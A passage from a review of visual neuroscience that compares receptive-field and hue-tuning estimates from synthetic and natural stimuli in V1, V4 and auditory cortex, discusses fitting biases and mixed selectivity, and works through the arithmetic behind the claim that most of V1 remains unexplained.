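Now suppose that the neuron squares its weighted sum. Two gratings that produce sums of a and b would give responses of a² and b² when shown separately, but shown together they give

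(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

The term 2ab arises only when two gratings are shown together, so an experiment that shows one grating at a time never measures it. A researcher who knows that the neuron squares its input can calculate the term, but only by assuming that the same rule holds when gratings are combined. An image made of 1,000 gratings contains 499,500 pairs of gratings, each with its own term of this kind.

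Experiments with gratings and other synthetic stimuli have revealed several nonlinearities in V1. David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, list contrast gain control, effects of light outside the classical receptive field, and cases where the response to a sequence of images differs from the sum of the responses to each image. They point out that some of these may matter more during natural vision than in those experiments.

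### From grating sequences to natural movies

David, Vinje and Gallant (2004) tested how well a model fitted to gratings predicts responses to natural input. They recorded from V1 in awake macaques and used three kinds of stimulus: a movie that imitated what a receptive field sees as the animal looks around a photograph, a rapid sequence of random gratings, and a rapid random sequence of photographic patches. This last sequence had the spatial structure of natural scenes but not their timing.

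The inputs to their model were the gratings that make up each frame, with separate weights for different phases, so it could describe simple cells, complex cells and anything in between. They fitted one version to the responses to gratings and another to the responses to the natural movie, then used both to predict the responses to a new stretch of movie.

On average, the model fitted to the movie predicted these responses more than twice as accurately as the other model, and it did better in over three quarters of the neurons. Some advantage was expected, because the test used held-out data from the movie-fitted model's own domain and was out of domain for the other model. But a twofold gap is large for a model designed to cover both kinds of cell.

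The excitatory parts of the two fits were more alike than the suppressive parts. During the natural movie, many neurons were suppressed more strongly late in the response, and the orientations and spatial frequencies that suppressed them also shifted. These differences in suppression accounted for the whole gap in accuracy. The photographic patches helped show that the movie's spatial structure and timing each contributed.

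In the 2005 study, David and Gallant asked how much a model could explain when they both fitted and tested it on natural movies. They used a simpler version called the Fourier power model, whose inputs are the squared strengths of the gratings in each frame. Squaring discards the phase, so the model treats a pattern and a slightly shifted copy of it alike, as a complex cell does. They compared this model with a linear model whose inputs were pixel brightnesses. Both models applied a threshold to the weighted sum of their inputs.

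For one neuron, apparently a complex cell, the linear model explained 3 percent of the response variance and the Fourier power model explained 37 percent. For another, apparently a simple cell, the linear model explained 29 percent and the Fourier power model 14 percent. Across all 72 neurons, the linear model explained an average of 13 percent and the Fourier power model 19 percent.

These figures are low partly because of noise, for which David and Gallant made two corrections. Noise in the test data limits the score of even a perfect model, as in the calculation of explainable variance described earlier. Noise in the fitting data also makes the weights inaccurate. To estimate both effects, they repeated the analysis on subsets of the data and extrapolated to unlimited data with the formulas

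1/ρ² = 1/ρ²ᵥ + A/M  and  1/ρ²ᵥ = 1/ρ²ᵢ + B/T

Here ρ² is the measured share of variance explained, M is the number of repeats in the test, T is the number of samples used for fitting, and A and B are constants estimated for each neuron. The share explained would be ρ²ᵥ without noise in the test data, and ρ²ᵢ without noise in either the test data or the fitting data. For the simple cell, the Fourier power model explained 10 percent of the variance when tested on a single repeat, 18 percent after correction for noise in the test data, and 25 percent after correction for both kinds of noise.

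After both corrections, the linear model explained 21 percent and the Fourier power model 40 percent, averaged over the 49 neurons with enough data. The 40 percent is an estimate of what a Fourier power model could explain with unlimited data, and the models that David and Gallant actually fitted explained less. A change of stimulus cannot account for the other 60 percent, because fitting and testing used the same kind of movie. David and Gallant attribute it to nonlinearities that the model leaves out.

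### Three stimulus sets, each used for fitting and testing

Talebi and Baker (2012) fitted separate LN models to responses to white noise, short bars and natural images, then tested each model on all three. They recorded from simple cells in area 18 of the cat, a visual area next to V1 that also receives input directly from the geniculate nucleus. They also used each model to predict tuning curves for gratings, which were not among the fitting stimuli.

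White noise often drove the cells weakly, so the filters it produced were noisy. Bars and natural images both produced clear filters and good predictions on held-out data. The models fitted to natural images were best at predicting responses to the other two stimulus sets, and they also predicted the grating tuning curves well. Held-out scores alone would not have shown how much better these models generalised than the models fitted to bars.

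The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers fitted the filters. xcorr's *Natural vs. synthetic stimuli for estimating receptive fields* (2012), a post on a neuroscience blog, points out that the fitting procedure favoured smooth filters when the stimuli were natural images. The procedure starts with all weights at zero, moves them in small steps towards the best fit, and stops when predictions on separate data get worse. Any filter can be written as a sum of patterns, some coarse and some fine. After n steps, the weight on a pattern has reached the fraction

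1 − (1 − αλ)ⁿ

of its final value, where α is the step size and λ measures how strongly the pattern varies in the stimuli. White noise has the same λ for every pattern, so stopping early shrinks the whole filter without changing its shape. In natural images, λ is much larger for coarse patterns. If αλ is 0.1 for a coarse pattern and 0.001 for a fine one, then after 20 steps the coarse pattern has reached 88 percent of its final weight and the fine one 2 percent.

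Early stopping biased the natural-image fits toward smooth receptive fields. This helped because real receptive fields are fairly smooth, but the white-noise fits had no such bias. A fairer comparison would apply the same smoothness penalty to all three.

xcorr also objects that Talebi and Baker fitted the output curve only after the filter, which can distort the filter, and that they should have refitted the curve for each new stimulus set to allow for gain control. Refitting would have made the test as lenient as the one on marmoset ganglion cells, and it would have helped to show whether the filters or the curves were at fault. Despite these objections, the post calls the results "pretty convincing".

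Natural images may also have given better results because they contain more of what the cells respond to. According to xcorr, the poor result for white noise is unsurprising, since the noise probably drove the cells weakly. Models fitted to bars and to natural images differed mainly in how well they captured preferences for spatial frequency, a difference that probably depends on the frequencies in each set.

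### What carries over between stimulus sets

Smyth and colleagues (2003) mapped the receptive fields of simple cells in ferrets using natural scenes, then compared the preferred orientation and spatial frequency that each map predicted with those measured using gratings. Across cells, the predicted and measured preferences correlated at 0.96 for orientation and 0.89 for spatial frequency. For many cells, the maps also predicted the width of the tuning curves. They concluded that these preferences are mostly linear and stay the same across types of stimulus.

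The maps were less successful at predicting how strongly the cells responded to the scenes. The researchers found signs that a cell's output curve grows steeper as its input increases, and that image content outside the classical receptive field, and orientations and spatial frequencies outside the cell's usual range, also affect how strongly it responds.

A map can succeed at one task and fail at the other because the orientation at which a tuning curve peaks is easier to predict than the height of the peak. If a neuron passes its weighted sum through any rising curve, the orientation that gives the largest sum also gives the largest response. Squaring the response, for example, narrows a bell-shaped tuning curve by about 30 percent but doesn't move its peak. A model can therefore predict a cell's preferred orientation even if it badly mispredicts the cell's firing rate. The cells also differ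 widely in their preferences, so the correlations of 0.96 and 0.89 are compatible with moderate errors in individual cells.

More recent models fitted to one set of stimuli have also predicted firing rates on others. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, recorded responses to 1,450 photographs and four sets of computer-generated textures. Each texture matched certain statistics of one of the photographs without reproducing its layout. The simplest set preserved only local structure, while the others also preserved more complex statistics.

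Cadena and colleagues predicted the responses by feeding the output of one internal layer of VGG-19, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, into a simple model of each neuron. They also fitted a whole convolutional network to the recordings. The two approaches did about equally well, and both beat an LN model and a bank of standard orientation filters. The best layer of VGG-19 explained 51.6 percent of the explainable variance in responses to new images, compared with 31 percent for its first layer.

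That figure is not directly comparable with David and Gallant's 40 percent. Cadena and colleagues showed each still image for 60 milliseconds and predicted one spike count per image, which is easier than predicting a response to a movie over time. They also kept only 166 of 262 neurons, those with at least 15 percent of their response variance attributable to the stimulus. However, their score comes from models they fitted, without extrapolation to unlimited data.

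Networks fitted to the photographs, or to any one of the texture sets, predicted responses to all five sets about equally well. This is good evidence that a flexible model can generalize beyond the exact stimuli used to fit it. But all four texture sets came from the same photographs and shared much of their local structure, so they were far closer to natural images than gratings or white noise are. The images also changed every 60 milliseconds, in random order, so the neurons had little chance to adapt to any one set, and the networks didn't have to predict how a cell changes after minutes of exposure to a different kind of stimulus.

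### How a fixed neuron can appear to change its filter

A filter fitted to a neuron's responses to gratings can differ from one fitted to its responses to a movie even if the neuron has not changed. This can happen when the model omits a nonlinearity and the stimuli contain correlated inputs.

Suppose a neuron's response depends on only one of two inputs, with r = x₁³, and a researcher fits the model r̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ in two experiments. In both, each input takes the values ±1 and ±3 equally often. In the first experiment, the two inputs are independent. The second is more like a natural scene. In half of its patches, both inputs are faint (±1) and vary independently. In the other half, both are strong (±3) and always have the same sign, like two points inside a large bright or dark object. The inputs then have a correlation of 0.9. The table also includes a linear neuron, r = x₁, for comparison.

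| Neuron | Best weights (w₁, w₂), independent inputs | Best weights (w₁, w₂), correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| r = x₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| r = x₁³ | (8.2, 0) | (4.8, 3.8) |

The correlation between the inputs and the cube together make a linear model give a large weight to x₂, which the neuron ignores. The cube makes the response to strong patches disproportionately large, and x₂ helps the model identify those patches because it agrees with x₁ there. With unlimited data, the model would give x₂ no weight if the neuron were linear or the inputs were independent.

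The weights (4.8, 3.8) explain 96 percent of the variance in a held-out test. With independent inputs they explain 57 percent, while the best straight-line model would explain 92 percent. A researcher who ran both experiments would see the receptive field spread from one input to two and might well call this adaptation.

Removing the correlation does not always remove the problem. Suppose instead that nine patches in ten are faint, with x₁ = ±1 and x₂ of the opposite sign, while in the tenth both inputs are +3 or both are −3. The correlation is zero, yet r̂ = 5x₁ + 4x₂ fits every response exactly, since 5 − 4 = 1 and 15 + 12 = 27.

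Christianson, Sahani and Linden (2008) showed mathematically that uncorrelated sounds with more complex statistical structure could still give auditory receptive fields false weights like those in the simulations by Meyer and colleagues. Only sounds whose values were fully independent across frequency and time reliably avoided false weights, and even estimates made with those sounds could miss parts of the true receptive field. Christianson and colleagues concluded that finding that a filter changes with the stimulus is not enough to demonstrate adaptation. The same holds for any other model whose form is too restrictive.

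Sharpee and colleagues (2008) measured the size of the effect in simple cells of the cat. They recorded responses to noise and to natural stimuli and estimated each cell's filter in two ways. The linear method takes the spike-triggered average and corrects it for correlations between pixels. The other method allows for an output curve of any shape. It searches for the filter whose output x carries the most information about when the cell fires:

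I = ∫ P(x | spike) log₂ [P(x | spike) / P(x)] dx

P(x) describes how often each filter output occurs in the stimulus, and P(x | spike) describes how often it occurs just before a spike. If the two distributions are the same, the filter's output is unrelated to firing and I is zero. Because the formula compares the outputs before spikes with all outputs from the same stimulus, the stimulus does not have to be Gaussian.

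The two methods gave similar filters under noise, as theory predicts, but sometimes gave very different ones under natural stimuli. The filters from the method that allowed for an output curve predicted responses better and differed less between noise and natural stimuli, so the linear method had exaggerated the change. These filters still differed significantly between the two kinds of stimuli, so the output curve did not explain all of the change.

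The result makes it harder to infer from the twofold gap in prediction in the macaque studies that the neurons changed. David and Gallant also corrected a spike-triggered average for the correlations in their movies and fitted the threshold afterwards. They acknowledged that this could bias the filter under natural stimuli by an unknown amount. Their method also suppressed patterns that were too faint in the movie to estimate reliably. Sharpee and colleagues found that such precautions improved the linear filters' predictions but distorted their spatial-frequency tuning. The gap is still real, because the grating model failed to predict responses to the movie, whatever the cause.

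The same problem occurs in studies of hearing. Researchers traditionally measure an auditory receptive field by playing pure tones and recording which frequencies excite the cell. Theunissen, Sen and Doupe (2000) worked in the auditory forebrain of songbirds and compared receptive fields measured with random sequences of short tones to those measured with birdsong. For many cells, the two receptive fields were strikingly different, and the one measured with song better predicted the cell's responses to song.

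Receptive fields estimated from synthetic and natural sounds could differ partly because the sounds differ in frequency or loudness. To control for this, Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012), in *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, matched synthetic ripples to animal vocalisations in average power, frequency content and modulation. Many cells' receptive fields still differed by more than recording noise would produce in a linear neuron. Bursts of closely spaced spikes did not explain the differences either. Laudanski and colleagues argue that nonlinear responses in auditory cortex make it hard to predict responses to vocalisations from responses to synthetic sounds.

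By contrast, *Stimulus-invariant processing and spectrotemporal reverse correlation in primary auditory cortex* reports that two kinds of ripple stimulus gave very similar receptive fields in ferrets. The two kinds were synthetic and closely related, so a model could generalize between them more easily than from tones or ripples to natural calls.

### Evidence for a change in the neurons

The strongest evidence for adaptation in V1 is how slowly the filters change. In an earlier paper, *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex*, Sharpee's group used the information-based method to compare cat neurons under noise and natural input matched for brightness and contrast. The filters became more sensitive to spatial frequencies that were scarce in the current stimulus, as efficient coding predicts. The change took from 40 seconds to many minutes. An unmodelled output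 curve would alter the fitted filter as soon as the new stimulus began, and would not make it keep drifting while the stimulus statistics stayed the same.

Other differences between noise and natural scenes are harder to attribute to adaptation. In *How Stimulus Statistics Affect The Receptive Fields of V1 Cells*, Almasi, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed anaesthetised cats alternating blocks of white noise and natural scenes with the same overall contrast. Their model could contain several filters, each with its own output function, and they chose the number of filters by testing predictions on separate data. Models fitted to natural scenes had about twice as many filters as models fitted to noise. Among cells with orientation-selective receptive fields, 78 percent had more filters under natural scenes and 8 percent had more under noise. The cells also fired about 78 percent more and responded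 about 11 milliseconds sooner to natural scenes.

Almasi and colleagues suggest that the cells adapt to improve their coding efficiency. They also give evidence for a simpler possibility, that white noise is too weak a stimulus to reveal all the filters. White noise spreads its contrast evenly over all patterns, including many that a V1 cell ignores. Natural scenes concentrate contrast in edges and contours, which closely match the filters of V1 cells. For one typical filter, the range of outputs was 1.7 under white noise and 5.9 under natural scenes of equal overall contrast. If a filter contributes to the response in proportion to the square of its output, its largest contributions would be about 12 times as great under natural scenes. A filter that was obvious under natural scenes could therefore be hidden by the variability of the responses to white noise.

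The relationship between the two sets of filters also fits this account. Almasi and colleagues asked whether combinations of a cell's natural-scene filters could reproduce the filters found with noise. In 90 percent of cells they could, because removing the part they didn't reproduce did not significantly worsen predictions of the responses to noise. The filters found with noise were therefore usually part of the same description of the cell, not a different one. Adaptation could produce this pattern by switching on extra filters, but a fixed cell would produce it too.

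*A Large Dataset of Macaque V1 Responses to Natural Images Revealed Complexity* reports that white noise has a similar limitation in monkeys. Networks fitted to the responses of 1,689 neurons to 30,000 to 50,000 photographs showed preferences for curves, textures and other complex patterns that white noise did not reveal. Neuroscientists still dispute whether such results justify starting with natural images.

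Felsen and colleagues (2005) tested which property of natural images affects responses in primary visual cortex, using synthetic images that shared only some of their statistics. Some had the natural power spectrum, which describes how strong the gratings in an image are, and others had the natural phases, which determine how the gratings line up. Edges appear where many gratings line up, so randomising the phases destroys edges even if every grating keeps its strength. Complex cells were more sensitive to their preferred features in natural images than in random ones because of the natural phases. Simple cells showed no such increase.

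This suggests that the Fourier power model lacks information about phase, which it discards before applying any weights. It therefore predicts the same response to two images with the same grating strengths, even if only one contains edges. If a cell responds more strongly to the image with edges, its gain could seem to change from one stimulus set to another even though the cell follows a single fixed rule.

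*Push-Pull Receptive Field Organization and Synaptic Depression* ran the same V1 model on drifting gratings and on natural images. The model neurons fired about a third as much for natural images as for gratings. With natural images, their excitatory and inhibitory inputs rose and fell in close balance, whereas a grating at the preferred orientation unbalanced them. Someone who fitted a simple filter to each set of responses would need different weights or a different gain for each, even though the circuit was the same.

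### Separating a changed neuron from a biased fit

The experiment proposed for the ganglion cells would also work in V1. The researcher would place the same test stimuli within long periods of noise and of natural scenes, and fit the model only to the responses to those stimuli.

Test stimuli can be too short or too long. Cortical neurons respond to the last few hundred milliseconds of input, and synapses weakened by recent use take time to recover. The previous scene therefore still directly affects the start of each response, which the researcher should discard. If the test goes on too long, however, the neurons begin to adapt to the test stimulus itself. Tests of a few seconds could avoid both problems for the slow adaptation that Sharpee's group reported. Adaptation that builds up and fades within a fraction of a second would be much harder to separate from an ordinary response to recent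 input.

The long periods should alternate several times, as the blocks did in Almasi and colleagues' experiment, to rule out a slow decline in the recording. If the filters shift after each change of surroundings and shift back when the earlier surroundings return, the neuron has changed. If the filters stay the same in the test periods but differ when fitted to the noise and the natural scenes themselves, the model is at fault.

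## Colour tuning in visual area V4, measured with plain patches and with natural scenes

Area V4 receives signals from primary visual cortex, largely through area V2. Neuroscientists first described V4 as a colour area in the 1970s and later found neurons there that respond to orientation, curvature, shape, depth or motion. The colour-selective neurons cluster in patches called globs, and within a glob the preferred hue changes gradually from one neuron to the next, in roughly the order of the colour wheel.

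Much of what is known about colour in V4 rests on tuning curves for hue, which researchers usually measure with coloured bars, gratings or simple shapes. If a neuron's curve peaks at orange, a researcher may conclude that the neuron's role is to signal orange. That conclusion assumes that hue affects the response in a similar way whatever else is in view. Benjamin, Ramkumar and colleagues (2019), in *Hue tuning curves in V4 change with visual context*, express this as a requirement that the response be separable, for example a function of hue added to, or multiplied by, a function of everything else. In either case the curve might shift up or down or stretch from one context to another, but its peak would stay at the same hue. Preferred orientation in V1 largely stays the same across contexts, and Benjamin and colleagues tested whether preferred hue in V4 does too.

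### Tuning in one context and tuning on average

The tuning measured in an experiment is P(Y|X, Z=z), the probability of a spike count Y given the hue X in a fixed context z, such as a blank screen. Tuning in natural vision is P(Y|X), which averages that probability over the contexts in which the hue occurs. A tuning curve plots the mean spike count under either distribution against the hue.

Suppose a neuron prefers red on smooth surfaces and green on textured ones, with these firing rates in spikes per second:

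| Hue | Smooth | Textured | Average if 20% of surfaces are textured | Average if 50% are | Average if 80% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 20 | 8 | 17.6 | 14 | 10.4 |
| Green | 10 | 18 | 11.6 | 14 | 16.4 |

An experimenter who uses smooth patches will conclude that this neuron prefers red. If most surfaces are textured, though, it fires more to green than to red on average. If half are textured, its average tuning curve is flat, even though hue changes its response by 10 spikes per second on both smooth and textured surfaces.

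In the table, red and green surfaces are equally likely to be textured. In nature, green often comes with the fine texture of leaves. Suppose a second neuron fires at 10 spikes per second on smooth surfaces and 20 on textured ones, whatever their hue. If 90 percent of green surfaces and 20 percent of red ones are textured, it averages 19 for green and 12 for red. Its P(Y|X) shows a preference for green that comes entirely from texture. To measure the effect of hue in natural scenes, a researcher has to change the hue and keep the rest of the scene the same.

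### The same neurons under plain colours and photographs

Benjamin and colleagues implanted a 96-electrode array in V4 in each of two macaques. The monkeys saw screens filled with a single hue and, at other times, 551 photographs of cities, animals, sports and other subjects. Each fixation on a photograph counted as a separate stimulus because it placed a different part of the picture in the receptive field.

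| | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Free | Fixed on the centre |
| Neurons | 90 | 80 |
| Presentations of plain colours | 7,173 | 1,119 |
| Fixations on photographs | 77,961 | 6,713 |
| Neurons with repeatable tuning to plain colours | 79 | 17 |

The first monkey's recordings took many sessions, and an electrode could have drifted from one neuron to another between sessions. The researchers therefore used a photograph session only if the neuron's hue tuning was the same in the plain-colour sessions before and after it.

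The researchers first used the plain-colour curves to predict responses to the photographs. For each fixation, they measured how much of each hue lay in the receptive field, multiplied each amount by the neuron's firing rate for that hue, and summed the results. They then added a constant to allow for a different average rate. They scored the predictions with a pseudo-R², a version of R² suited to spike counts. In the first monkey, the predictions for all but one neuron scored below zero, which is worse than guessing the average rate. One neuron fired most for orange when the screen was a plain colour, but in photographs it fired most during fixations on bluish parts.

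A negative score does not prove that the preferred hues had changed. Because the researchers did not rescale the predictions, a large enough drop in sensitivity to hue would also make the score negative, as in the earlier examples with a changed gain. The neurons might also have responded so strongly to other features of the photographs that hue had little effect on their responses. Benjamin and colleagues therefore estimated a second hue tuning curve for each neuron from the photographs and correlated it with the first, which compares only the shapes of the curves.

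### Three estimates of hue tuning in photographs

The simplest of their three models was a generalized linear model of the LN form, with an exponential output curve. Its inputs were the amounts of 16 hues in the receptive field, with vivid pixels counting for more than greyish ones. Its 16 weights served as the tuning curve. In the first monkey, this model predicted responses to held-out photographs better than the plain-colour curves did. But the correlation between a neuron's two tuning curves averaged 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.06.

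The correlations varied widely around the average, and some neurons had similar curves under both kinds of stimulus. Some would be similar by chance even if the two curves were unrelated. If both curves are cosine waves around the colour wheel, with peaks an angle δ apart, their correlation is cos δ. If the peaks were placed at random, δ would be less than 60 degrees in either direction for a third of neurons, giving them correlations above 0.5. Benjamin and colleagues found that the actual spread was close to the one they got by comparing the plain-colour curves of different neurons. In a 2022 revision, they also compared the preferred hues directly and found a correlation of −0.02.

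Noise alone can lower a correlation, so the researchers divided the photograph data in two, estimated a tuning curve from each half and correlated the two curves. These correlations were much higher than those between the photograph and plain-colour curves, even though each curve came from only half the photograph data.

Unlike the linear model, the second model can represent interactions between hues, such as a neuron responding to orange only when blue is also present. It consists of a large set of small decision trees fitted one after another. Using the same 16 inputs, it predicted the responses more accurately than the linear model, which confirmed that hues interact. Its tuning curves were similar to the linear model's and again only weakly related to the plain-colour curves.

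Neither model included information about texture or shape, so in both, a neuron's response to leaves could have looked like a response to green. For the third model, the researchers passed the whole image around the point of gaze through VGG16, a network closely related to the one Cadena and colleagues used for V1. They then fitted decision trees to predict each neuron's firing rate from one of the network's later layers.

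Benjamin and colleagues tried to obtain tuning curves from this model by showing it plain colours. But when they fitted the model to simulated neurons with known hue tuning, its responses to plain colours did not reproduce that tuning. They think a likely reason is that plain screens are very different from the natural images on which VGG16 was trained.

They therefore made small changes to photographs instead. For each of eight ranges of hue, they shifted the pixels in that range towards grey and recorded how much the predicted firing rate changed. They did this at levels from 5 to 100 percent and averaged the change in firing rate over all the test photographs. The slope of the average change against the amount of colour removed gave one point on the tuning curve for each hue range. This method accurately recovered the tuning of the simulated neurons. For the real neurons, it again gave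 curves that differed from the plain-colour curves by more than noise could explain.

The strength of hue's effect on a neuron's firing changed as well as the neuron's preferred hue. Its strength in photographs was only weakly related to its strength on plain screens, and many neurons were sensitive to hue in one setting but not the other.

Evidence from the second monkey is weaker. The linear model could hardly predict its neurons' responses, and the decision trees gave repeatable tuning for only two of them. With the VGG16 model, every neuron compared had a higher correlation between halves of the photograph data than between photographs and plain colours. But the researchers had selected neurons partly for agreement between the halves, which would have favoured this result.

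### Whether the encoding model produced the difference

The plain-colour curves are averages of recorded firing rates, while the photograph curves are derived from a fitted model. If the model is wrong, the two could differ even if the neuron's tuning is the same. This happened in the previous section's example with correlated inputs, and hues in photographs are also correlated.

Benjamin and colleagues reply that three models with different assumptions led to the same conclusion. They also found that neurons whose responses the VGG16 model predicted poorly were no more likely than others to show a change in tuning. If poor fits were responsible for the changes, those neurons should have shown them more often.

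Comparing halves of the data can reveal random error but not bias, although they also argue that it would have revealed any fault in the method. If a model attributes to green a response that leaves cause, it will do so in both halves, and the two curves will agree. The simulations are a better check for bias, but the simulated neurons responded linearly to hue and to nothing else. They show that the method would have detected ordinary hue tuning if it had been there, but not that it measures average tuning accurately in a neuron that combines hue with shape and texture. The evidence that plain-colour tuning does not carry over to natural scenes is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular tuning curve in those scenes.

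A more direct test would be to show the altered photographs to the animal. Virgili and Marre describe experiments of this kind in the retina, which record a cell's responses to slightly altered natural images. In V4, the experimenter could remove one hue from a photograph, show both versions and subtract one response from the other. This would measure the difference that Benjamin and colleagues had to estimate with a model.

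Attention could also have affected the comparison. V4 neurons respond more strongly to a colour the animal is looking for, and the first monkey chose where to look. If it attended mostly to foreground objects, and these tended to have certain hues, the estimated tuning would be biased. Benjamin and colleagues doubt that this effect is large enough to explain the result. They also doubt that the result comes from colour constancy, the tendency of a surface to keep its apparent colour under different lighting. Most V4 neurons shift their hue tuning when a scene's lighting changes, but over thousands of fixations under varied lighting this should mainly blur the average tuning curve.

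### Mixed selectivity

Benjamin and colleagues prefer the explanation that V4 neurons respond to combinations of hue and other features, a property known as nonlinear mixed selectivity. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term "mixed selectivity" to describe neurons in prefrontal cortex during a complex task. A neuron that adds its responses to red and to squares also mixes features, but linearly, so its hue tuning has the same shape for squares and triangles.

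A population of neurons that mix colour with context can still signal colour reliably, although the firing rate of any one of them doesn't reveal the hue unless the context is also known. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, give an example with two shapes and two colours. In a pure code, one neuron responds to squares, one to triangles, one to red and one to blue, so a red square activates two neurons. In a mixed code, each of four neurons responds to one combination of shape and colour, so a red square activates one neuron.

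Treat the four firing rates as coordinates of a point. Changing a red square to a red triangle switches one neuron off and another on in both codes, so the squared distance between the two points is 2. But the pure code used two active neurons to achieve this and the mixed code only one. If the mixed code may use as much energy, which Johnston and colleagues define as the sum of the squared firing rates, its squared distance doubles to 4. Noise then has to be about 1.4 times as large to turn one stimulus into the other. For K features, with each neuron responding to a combination of O of them, the general result is

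(smallest squared distance) / (energy) = 2O / K

More mixing therefore always separates the stimuli better for the same energy. Johnston and colleagues found that it reduced decoding errors by orders of magnitude in many cases. But more mixing also requires more neurons. With six features that each take ten values, a pure code needs 60 neurons, a code for pairs needs 1,500, and a code for complete combinations needs a million.

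Benjamin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from Fisher information, which limits how precisely any decoder can estimate a feature θ from the population. For neurons whose spike counts vary randomly with a variance equal to the mean (Poisson noise), it is

F(θ) = Σᵢ (1/fᵢ)(∂fᵢ/∂θ)²

where fᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i. Each neuron contributes according to how steeply its rate changes with θ. If every neuron responds to k features instead of one, k times as many neurons contribute to the estimate of each feature. The advantage shrinks if responding to more features makes a neuron less sensitive to each. If the slopes fall by a factor of √k while the rates stay the same, it disappears. Benjamin and colleagues consider it unlikely that the best number of features per neuron is exactly one, especially when features occur together in nature, as hue and shape do.

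These arguments explain why mixing might be useful, but not why hue tuning in V4 should change as much as it did. Johnston and colleagues' red-square neuron prefers red among squares and does not respond to triangles, so it never prefers blue. Its response is the product of a response to red and a response to squares, which makes it separable in the sense described earlier. To reverse its colour preference between shapes, a neuron would have to respond to something like red squares and blue triangles. Both kinds of neuron have mixed selectivity, but only the second kind resembles the neuron in the table.

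### Coloured objects in inferotemporal cortex

Neurons further along the visual pathway can combine hue with shape and still keep much the same hue tuning. In *The representation of colored objects in macaque color patches*, Chang, Bao and Tsao (2017) recorded from three colour-selective patches of inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They showed 82 images from ten categories, including faces, fruit and gratings, each in eight hues. Because they recoloured the images themselves, they could compare hue tuning across categories without an encoding model.

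The average correlation between a neuron's hue tuning for different categories was 0.53 in the central patch and 0.69 and 0.71 in the two anterior patches. Outside the patches it was 0.12, but only 9 of the 33 neurons recorded there were significantly tuned to colour, so noise may explain much of the low correlation. All three patches also carried information about shape.

The two studies made different comparisons, in different brain areas. Chang and colleagues compared objects with other objects, while Benjamin and colleagues compared photographs with a blank coloured screen about 55 degrees wide, many times the width of a V4 receptive field. Such a screen has no edges or texture, so it may fail to activate part of the colour system. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes recordings in V1 in which 11 percent of neurons preferred colour and another 29 percent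 responded to both colour and brightness patterns. The second group responded poorly or not at all to broad patterns, so most of them would probably respond little, if at all, to a plain screen.

Plain screens might therefore be the exception, and hue tuning measured with coloured shapes might match tuning in photographs more closely. Benjamin and colleagues think it more likely that many spatial features alter hue tuning, so no single set of simple stimuli would be representative. They cite an earlier study in which most of the 60 V4 neurons tested showed an interaction between colour and shape, even with simple shapes.

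## How much of primary visual cortex experiments have sampled

The recordings described so far cover only the neurons that experimenters found and kept, and only the stimuli that they chose. In 2005, after researchers had studied V1 for some 40 years, Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated how much these two choices had left out. They concluded that as much as 85 percent of what V1 does was still unaccounted for.

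### The arithmetic behind 85 percent

The estimate combines two fractions. One is s, the share of V1 neurons that experiments have adequately sampled. The other is v, the share of the variance in those neurons' responses that models explain under natural viewing:

share unaccounted for = 1 − s·v

In his lecture slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimates that experiments have sampled about 40 percent of V1 neurons and that models explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in their responses. Multiplying these shares gives 12 to 16 percent of V1 explained, which leaves 84 to 88 percent unexplained.

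To estimate s, Olshausen listed three groups of neurons that experimenters tend to miss. Between 5 and 10 percent of neurons have spikes too small to pick up, another 5 to 10 percent don't seem to respond to visual stimuli, and 50 to 60 percent fire too rarely. If no neuron belonged to more than one group, experimenters would miss 60 to 80 percent and sample 20 to 40 percent. If the groups overlapped completely, experimenters would sample 40 to 50 percent. Olshausen allowed for some overlap, settled on 40 percent and called that estimate generous.

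The value of v comes from testing models on natural movies. David and Gallant's 40 percent of explainable variance is at the top of the range, and some tests gave much lower scores. In one, Olshausen and three colleagues measured the filters of cat V1 neurons with a pseudo-random pattern, then used them to predict responses to natural movies. They refitted the output curve to the movies but kept the filter fixed. For most neurons, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was below 0.5, so the model explained less than a quarter of the variance, although noise in the recordings accounts for part of the shortfall.

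Models also make different kinds of errors in V1 than in the lateral geniculate nucleus, where a linear model mainly gets the size of responses wrong. In V1, Olshausen writes in his part of the review by Carandini and colleagues, models miss many bursts of activity altogether and predict others that never happen. A gain control can't add the missing bursts because it only changes the size of predicted ones.

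The table shows how the percentage unaccounted for changes with the two fractions.

| Neurons sampled | 20% of variance explained | 35% explained | 50% explained | 100% explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96 | 93 | 90 | 80 |
| 40% | 92 | 86 | 80 | 60 |
| 60% | 88 | 79 | 70 | 40 |
| 100% | 80 | 65 | 50 | 0 |

The network that Cadena and colleagues later used explained about half of the explainable variance, though only for still images and for neurons that responded fairly reliably. Using that figure in the formula lowers the estimate of the unexplained share from about 86 to 80 percent. Even a perfect model of the sampled neurons would leave 60 percent, because the formula counts all unsampled neurons as unexplained.

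The figure of 85 percent unaccounted for rests on the strong assumption that existing models explain none of the variance in the neurons nobody sampled. If they explain a share u of it, the total share accounted for is s·v + (1 − s)·u, where s is the share of neurons sampled and v is the share of variance explained in those neurons. If the missed neurons behave just like the sampled ones, u equals v, and with v at 0.35 the share unaccounted for is 65 percent. The 85 percent figure is therefore an upper estimate, and how far it is too high depends on how much the missed neurons resemble the sampled ones.

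### Why electrodes favour neurons that fire often

In a traditional experiment, the researcher slowly lowers a fine electrode into the cortex and stops when it picks up spikes from a single neuron. A neuron that stays silent while the electrode passes goes unnoticed. Suppose the researcher listens for ten seconds at each position and needs to hear five spikes to notice a neuron. If spikes arrive at random, a neuron that averages one spike per second has a 97 percent chance of being noticed. At one spike every two seconds the chance is 56 percent, and at one every ten seconds it is 0.4 percent.

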